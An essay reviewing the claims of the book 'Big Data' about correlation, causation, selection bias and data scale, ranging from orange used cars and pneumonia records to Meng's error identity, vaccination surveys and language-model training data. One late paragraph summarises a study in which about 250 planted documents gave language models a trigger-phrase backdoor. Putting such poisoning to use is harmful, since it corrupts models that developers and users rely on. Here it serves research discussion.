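The orange used cars make a good exercise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of careful owners' cars have defects, compared with 15 percent of other cars. Careful owners hold 80 percent of the orange cars and 20 percent of the rest. Colour itself has no effect. Then:

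P(defect | orange) = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

P(defect | another colour) = 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%

A buyer who knows nothing else about the cars should choose an orange one. Suppose a dealer then paints every car orange. The cars that were already orange still have a defect rate of 7 percent, and the others still have 13 percent. If one car in twenty was orange to begin with, P(defect | do(orange)) is the average for the whole stock, 12.7 percent. Repainting has not fixed any defects, and buyers can no longer use colour to find a good car. Oram makes the related point that calculations affecting people tempt some of them to game the system.

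Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier call it ridiculous to advise owners to paint their cars orange. Strangely, they offer this as a reason not to ask why orange cars are better. But anyone who finds the advice ridiculous has already considered why, and decided that paint does not affect engines. One explanation they mention is that orange cars may be easier to see, and so have fewer accidents. If so, colour is a real cause, and painting a new car orange would be sensible.

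The correlation between orange paint and fewer defects may not exist. In a 2012 contest on the data-science site Kaggle, orange cars appeared to have about half the usual rate of defects. According to INFORMS (2016), the analysts used a standard test to calculate a probability of less than 1 percent that such a pattern would arise by chance, but they had applied the test wrongly and the finding proved inconclusive. Even a correctly calculated 1 percent would be weaker evidence if the analysts had tested many features of the cars, because each additional test is another opportunity for a chance match. Google's search through millions of queries was likely to turn up chance matches for the same reason.

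### Asthma and pneumonia

A ranking can also fail for causal reasons. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) revisits a 1990s project that used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a simpler model trained on the same data associated asthma with a lower risk of dying.

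In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others. Doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used a model trained on these records to send them home would have removed the treatment that made them appear safe. The researchers decided against using their neural network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or a worse one, without anyone being able to tell.

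Like someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the hospital only wanted a prediction, in this case of who was at risk. But the risk depended partly on the care it planned to change. A risk ranking is safe to act on only if the action leaves the reasons for the correlation in place, or changes them in a way that people understand.

The book's hypothetical cancer patients, who went into remission after taking aspirin with orange juice, present the same difficulty. Perhaps only patients who were already recovering felt well enough to drink the juice. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier point out this kind of mistake elsewhere. When Louis Pasteur gave his rabies vaccine to a nine-year-old boy in 1885 and the boy survived, they note, newspapers credited the vaccine. But only about one in seven people bitten by a rabid dog develops the disease, so the boy had roughly an 85 percent chance of surviving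 anyway. Millions of medical records are much better evidence than one boy, but doctors would still need to ask what would have happened without the treatment. Such a correlation could justify starting a trial of aspirin and orange juice, especially as both are cheap and fairly safe, but it could not justify stopping chemotherapy.

### Punishing people for predictions

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier themselves firmly oppose punishing people for what a computer predicts they will do. They report that parole boards in more than half of American states already used predictions from data when deciding whom to release. They object partly because blaming someone means holding that the person's choice caused the act, which a correlation cannot establish. They add that a prediction used to keep someone in prison can never be proved wrong, because the prisoner cannot show that release would have been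 harmless.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's example is the criminologist Richard Berk, who claimed to predict with at least 75 percent accuracy which people on parole would be involved in a homicide. They object that a parole board relying on him would be wrong one time in four. The board could be wrong much more often about the prisoners it kept locked up. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prisoners would kill someone if released, and that the model correctly classifies 75 percent of killers and 75 percent of everyone else. It would flag 75 future killers and 2,475 other people, so about 97 percent of those it flagged would never have killed anyone.

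Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger think even help can amount to a penalty. They imagine social workers who can predict with 95 percent accuracy which teenagers will drop out of school. Not stepping in would seem negligent, but the attention might stigmatize the teenagers for something they had not done. For important decisions about individuals, the book recommends that companies disclose the data and algorithm, have an expert certify them, and give people a way to refute the prediction. The essay adds that "common sense must be permitted to override the spreadsheets". People would probably need to ask why the computer made a prediction before they could refute it or know when to override it.

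### *Framers*

In 2021, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier published *Framers* with Francis de Véricourt, a defence of mental models, or "frames", which they describe as combining causal thinking, counterfactuals (imagining how things might have been different) and constraints that keep the imagination useful. They regard this ability as a human advantage over computers. One of their examples is halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers identified with the help of a machine-learning model. They give much of the credit to the people who chose to search for molecules by their effect on bacteria instead of by their resemblance to known drugs.

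*Framers* changes the emphasis substantially. In 2013 Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier described causal intuition mainly as a mental shortcut that creates an illusion of understanding, whereas in *Framers* causal thinking lets people understand the world and change it. The two books are still compatible on the narrower claim. A city can rank buildings without a theory of fire, and someone with a causal frame can then decide what to do about them. Similarly, the halicin researchers used predictions to choose promising molecules, then tested in the laboratory whether they killed bacteria. *Framers* does revise the suggestion that asking why is usually a distraction, though *Big Data* had left some room for this by ending with praise for human creativity and intuition.

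### Causal questions for language models

Language models complicate the contrast between people who reason about causes and machines that find correlations. They learn by predicting text, but in much of that text people explain causes and report experiments. A model can therefore correctly answer that painting a car will not fix its engine without working this out from data about cars. To rule out remembered answers, researchers invent systems whose parts have meaningless names, tell the model which parts affect which, and ask what would happen if one changed.

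*CounterBench* (2025) tested language models on 1,000 formal counterfactual questions, many with nonsense names, and most did little better than guessing. Guiding them to work step by step and review their mistakes raised their scores considerably. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) covered interventions and observations as well as counterfactuals. It trained fairly small models by rewarding correct answers to probability questions about causal diagrams. Models that started out reasonably competent became substantially more accurate, partly because they made fewer errors in intermediate calculations, while weaker ones gained less.

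Newer models have far surpassed the ones in these studies, so the low scores from early 2025 are poor evidence of what language models can do now. A more lasting limitation is that the questions state the causal relations. The hospital with the pneumonia records wasn't given those relations, and its doctors had to explain why patients with asthma were surviving.

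## Whether more data makes up for errors and bias

A computer drew the wrong conclusion from the pneumonia records even though they were accurate. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also defend using inaccurate records when there are enough of them, and their best evidence comes from machine translation.

### From parliamentary records to the web

In the 1990s IBM developed Candide, a translation program that did not rely on rules of grammar. Its designers gave a computer about three million pairs of sentences from Canadian parliamentary records, which appear in both English and French, and had it estimate which word or phrase in one language best matched one in the other. Translations improved sharply at first, but progress then slowed and IBM eventually stopped funding the work.

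Google entered machine translation in 2006 with every translation it could find, including company websites, European Union documents and scanned books. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier report that Google's system translated more accurately than any other, despite the uneven quality of this material. They credit the amount of data, not a cleverer algorithm. Franz Och, who led Google's team, gave the same explanation in Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011): "The magic comes from these massive amounts of data."

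More than a decade separated the two systems, and computers had become much faster, so this was not a controlled comparison. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also write that Google's data set was tens of thousands of times larger than Candide's. They seem to have divided Google's 95 billion English sentences by IBM's three million sentence pairs. But the English sentences came from ordinary web pages and had no translations attached. Google used them to learn which English words tend to follow others. This helps a program write fluent English but doesn't help it learn what a French word means.

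An experiment at Microsoft around 2000 is better evidence that more data helps. To improve the grammar checker in Word, Michele Banko and Eric Brill tested four algorithms on increasing amounts of text, up to a billion words. The algorithm that was least accurate with little text improved from 75 percent to over 95 percent and became the most accurate. The one that had started best, at about 86 percent, reached almost 94 percent and became the least accurate. But as Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier describe it, the experiment varied only the amount of text, so it does not show how many errors a larger collection can contain and still be better than a smaller one.

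Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the general argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* in 2009, four years before the book. They compare the Brown Corpus, a collection of a million English words with hand-corrected grammatical labels, with a trillion words that Google had gathered from unfiltered web pages. The web collection had no labels and was full of mistakes, but they argue that its size outweighed these drawbacks because it captured even very rare uses of language. They advised memorizing phrases on a huge scale instead of looking for general rules. They also report a similar result with photographs, where a program that filled gaps in a picture with pieces of other pictures worked badly when it had thousands to choose from and quite well when it had millions.

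Halevy and colleagues also explain that translation suits this approach because people translate documents every day for their own purposes, which gives a computer a vast supply of examples that nobody had to prepare for it. Another reason is probably that bad translations of a phrase tend to differ from one another while good ones are similar, so the most common version is usually sound. Unlike a poll, a translation system also doesn't need its examples to represent the population.

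### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier imagine measuring the temperature of a vineyard. If the grower has only one thermometer, it must be accurate, but cheap sensors will do if there is one on each of several hundred vines. Suppose each sensor is typically wrong by 1 degree and the errors are random and independent. The average of 400 sensors will typically be wrong by only 1/√400, or 0.05 degrees. But if every sensor reads half a degree too high because it hangs in the sun, the average will also be half a degree too high, however many sensors the grower buys.

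Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier recognize this, and specify that the sensors must not introduce a systematic bias. They are less careful about data on people, claiming that the old biases of samples and questionnaires disappear when companies collect data passively, while people go about their lives. Their example is the network scientist Albert-László Barabási's study of mobile phone calls, which they describe as following the spirit of N = all. The calls came from a single phone company that served about a fifth of one country's population.

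Passive collection avoids misleading answers to questions, but it doesn't avoid selection bias, the error that arises when the cases recorded differ systematically from those left out. The economist Tim Harford's *Big Data: Are we making a big mistake?* (2014) gives the example of the Literary Digest, an American magazine that tried to forecast the 1936 presidential election by posting forms to 10 million people, a quarter of the electorate. It counted 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 55 percent to 41. Roosevelt won by 61 percent to 37. The pollster George Gallup, who reportedly conducted about 3,000 interviews, forecast a comfortable victory for Roosevelt. The Digest had taken its addresses from car registrations and telephone directories, which favoured richer people, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to reply.

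Harford thinks enthusiasts for big data risk repeating the Digest's mistake. Boston's Street Bump app, for instance, uses the motion sensor in a driver's phone to report potholes. The city can record every bump every user drives over, but without some correction it will find more potholes in young, affluent areas, where more people own smartphones. Harford calls N = all "a seductive illusion" in cases like this.

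*Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012) listed reasons for caution about using Twitter, then a popular source, to study public opinion. Some people had several accounts, and some accounts were automated. By Twitter's count, 40 percent of active users signed in only to read. Most researchers could obtain only about a tenth or a hundredth of public tweets, without knowing how the company had chosen them. If Twitter had removed tweets containing certain words, a count of topics would be wrong however many tweets it included.

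Some data sets are complete. Computers have analysed every possible chess position with six pieces or fewer. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also cite a study that detected match-fixing in sumo wrestling by using the entire record of bouts, which took up less space than a typical digital photo. The rules of chess and the official sumo results define what "all" means in these cases, but nothing comparable defines it for potholes or the public mood.

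### Meng's identity

How much harm can a slight selection bias do? The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact answer:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average among the people recorded minus the average in the whole population. The term f is the share of the population recorded, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether it was recorded. If people with different answers are equally likely to appear in the data, ρ is zero.

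To prove the formula, let X be a person's answer, and let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. The average answer among those recorded is mean(RX)/f. Subtracting the population average, mean(X), leaves (mean(RX) − f × mean(X))/f. The numerator is the covariance of R and X, which equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives the formula. The proof holds however the data were gathered, but it assumes that the recorded answers are true.

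Suppose that voters are evenly split between two candidates, so that σ is 0.5, and that 1 percent of them tell pollsters their choice. One candidate's supporters are slightly more reluctant, and 0.95 percent of them answer, compared with 1.05 percent of the others. That makes ρ about −0.005, and:

error = −0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

The poll therefore gives the candidate 47.5 percent instead of 50, an error of 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of n voters has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is also 2.5 points when n is 400. One percent of eligible American voters in 2016 was about 2.3 million people, so polling them would be about as informative as polling 400 people chosen at random. "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves," Meng writes. The usual formula would give the larger poll a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though its estimate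 is off by 2.5 points.

The figure of 0.005 is realistic, since Meng estimated a correlation of about that size for Donald Trump's supporters from a large online survey before the 2016 election. The Literary Digest did far worse. Its 20-point error in Roosevelt's share is typical of a random sample of about six people.

The same formula also supports part of Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's case. In the table, the correlation stays at 0.005 and the standard deviation at 0.5, while the share of the population recorded increases.

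| Share recorded | Error, in percentage points | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.5 | 400 |
| 10 percent | 0.75 | 4,400 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 40,000 |
| 80 percent | 0.125 | 160,000 |

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier recommend getting close to all the data, which is clearly valuable, though in practice the correlation between being recorded and the value being measured might change as coverage grows. They write that what matters is a data set's size relative to the whole, and Meng agrees. Meng compares records covering 80 percent of a population with a 1 percent survey that only 60 percent of people answer. The records are more accurate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's.

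Tweets and pothole reports fall far short of 80 percent coverage. An analyst also cannot estimate ρ from the data alone, because the data don't include the people who were left out. Giving extra weight to under-represented groups often reduces the error, but Meng argues that in a large population it will hardly ever make the data as good as a random sample.

### A test on vaccination surveys

Measuring ρ requires a trustworthy count to compare the data with. For COVID-19 vaccination in the US, the CDC's official records of first doses provided one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues including Meng, compared these records with three online surveys of American adults.

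The largest survey, which recruited people through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A survey by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, was 4.2 points too high. Its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

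Ipsos had recruited its panel by post, and it supplied tablets and internet access to members who had no internet at home. The Facebook survey reached only Facebook users, and its organizers adjusted the results for age and gender but not for education or race. People without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. The missing adjustments can't fully explain the error, because the Census Bureau did adjust for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points.

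The official records may also have been wrong, but Bradley and colleagues calculated that even if the records were off by 5 percent, the Facebook survey would still have been at least 14 points too high. The survey's organizers had a better defence when they said they had designed it to compare places, groups and times, not to measure the overall level. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier likewise value large data sets for the detail they provide on small groups. But the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated the pace of vaccination. Its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the CDC's in March, though much better by May.

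A comparison in India also found the larger survey less accurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37 percent for a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents, and 14 percent for one with 2,700. But choosing a different survey does not guarantee accuracy. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 estimates of vaccination and found that 29 differed significantly from the official rate, with a median error of 9.8 points across all 34. A large sample makes a biased estimate look precise, though it does not cause the bias.

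### Deep learning

In 2016, Google began moving its translation service from a system that relied on enormous tables of phrases to deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Eric Lehman, then at Google, recalled in a remark reproduced by the blogger Willison that "past advantages were sort of wiped out", and that a small startup beat Google's new translator on benchmarks. This counts against the book's explanation of Google's success, because a startup could hardly have caught up so quickly if the amount of translated text had been decisive.

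Halevy and colleagues had also backed the wrong kind of model. They preferred simple counts of words and phrases, and doubted the value of abstract representations that correspond to no particular word. Neural networks depend on such representations. But the group's advice to learn from unlabelled text, because there is so much more of it, turned out to be excellent. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, similarly led Lehman to think that learning from raw text could largely replace huge amounts of user feedback.

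Research on images supports the claim about messiness more directly. Gupta (2017) observed in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that models and computing power had grown every year while the available data sets had not kept up. With colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon, he trained networks on 300 million images whose labels contained many errors. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) report in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images. Each tenfold increase brought a similar gain, so more data kept helping, but each additional image helped less.

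Language models are the best evidence for the book's preference for quantity. They begin their training much as Google's translator learned English, by predicting words in messy web text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested the value of more text while holding total computing fixed. They trained a model a quarter of the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text, and it performed better on most tasks.

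Developers were still selective about the data they used, however. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI prepared the training data for GPT-3, an early large language model. The developers started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and kept 570 gigabytes, just over 1 percent. They filtered out pages that did not resemble sources they trusted and removed near-duplicates. They then trained the model on Wikipedia about three times over, but on less than half of the remaining web text.

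Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested how far such filtering should go. They trained models on web collections filtered and deduplicated to different degrees. With suitable training settings, up to ten passes through a strictly filtered collection could produce a better model than one pass through a collection ten times larger that contained it. Both options take about the same computing, so a developer with a fixed computing budget could do better by repeating good text than by training on new but worse text. The filtered collections were still far larger than Candide's, and developers could assemble them only by starting with an enormous amount of messy text, so this is not a return to IBM's approach.

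More data does not necessarily dilute bad data, either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents in training data to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model they tried, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the vineyard, one faulty sensor among hundreds barely changes the average. A language model doesn't average its documents, and it can learn a rare pattern as well as a common one. Halevy and colleagues counted this as an advantage of large collections, but it also lets a model learn rare patterns that someone has planted.

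Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier foresaw that vast amounts of untidy text would work better than small amounts of careful translation, but not how much would depend on better algorithms, or that developers with nearly the whole web available would work so hard to discard most of it. Filtering also brings back the problem of selection, because a program that keeps pages resembling an encyclopedia will tend to leave out people who don't write that way. This may do little harm to a model's grammar, but it matters to anyone who uses the model to find out what the public thinks.
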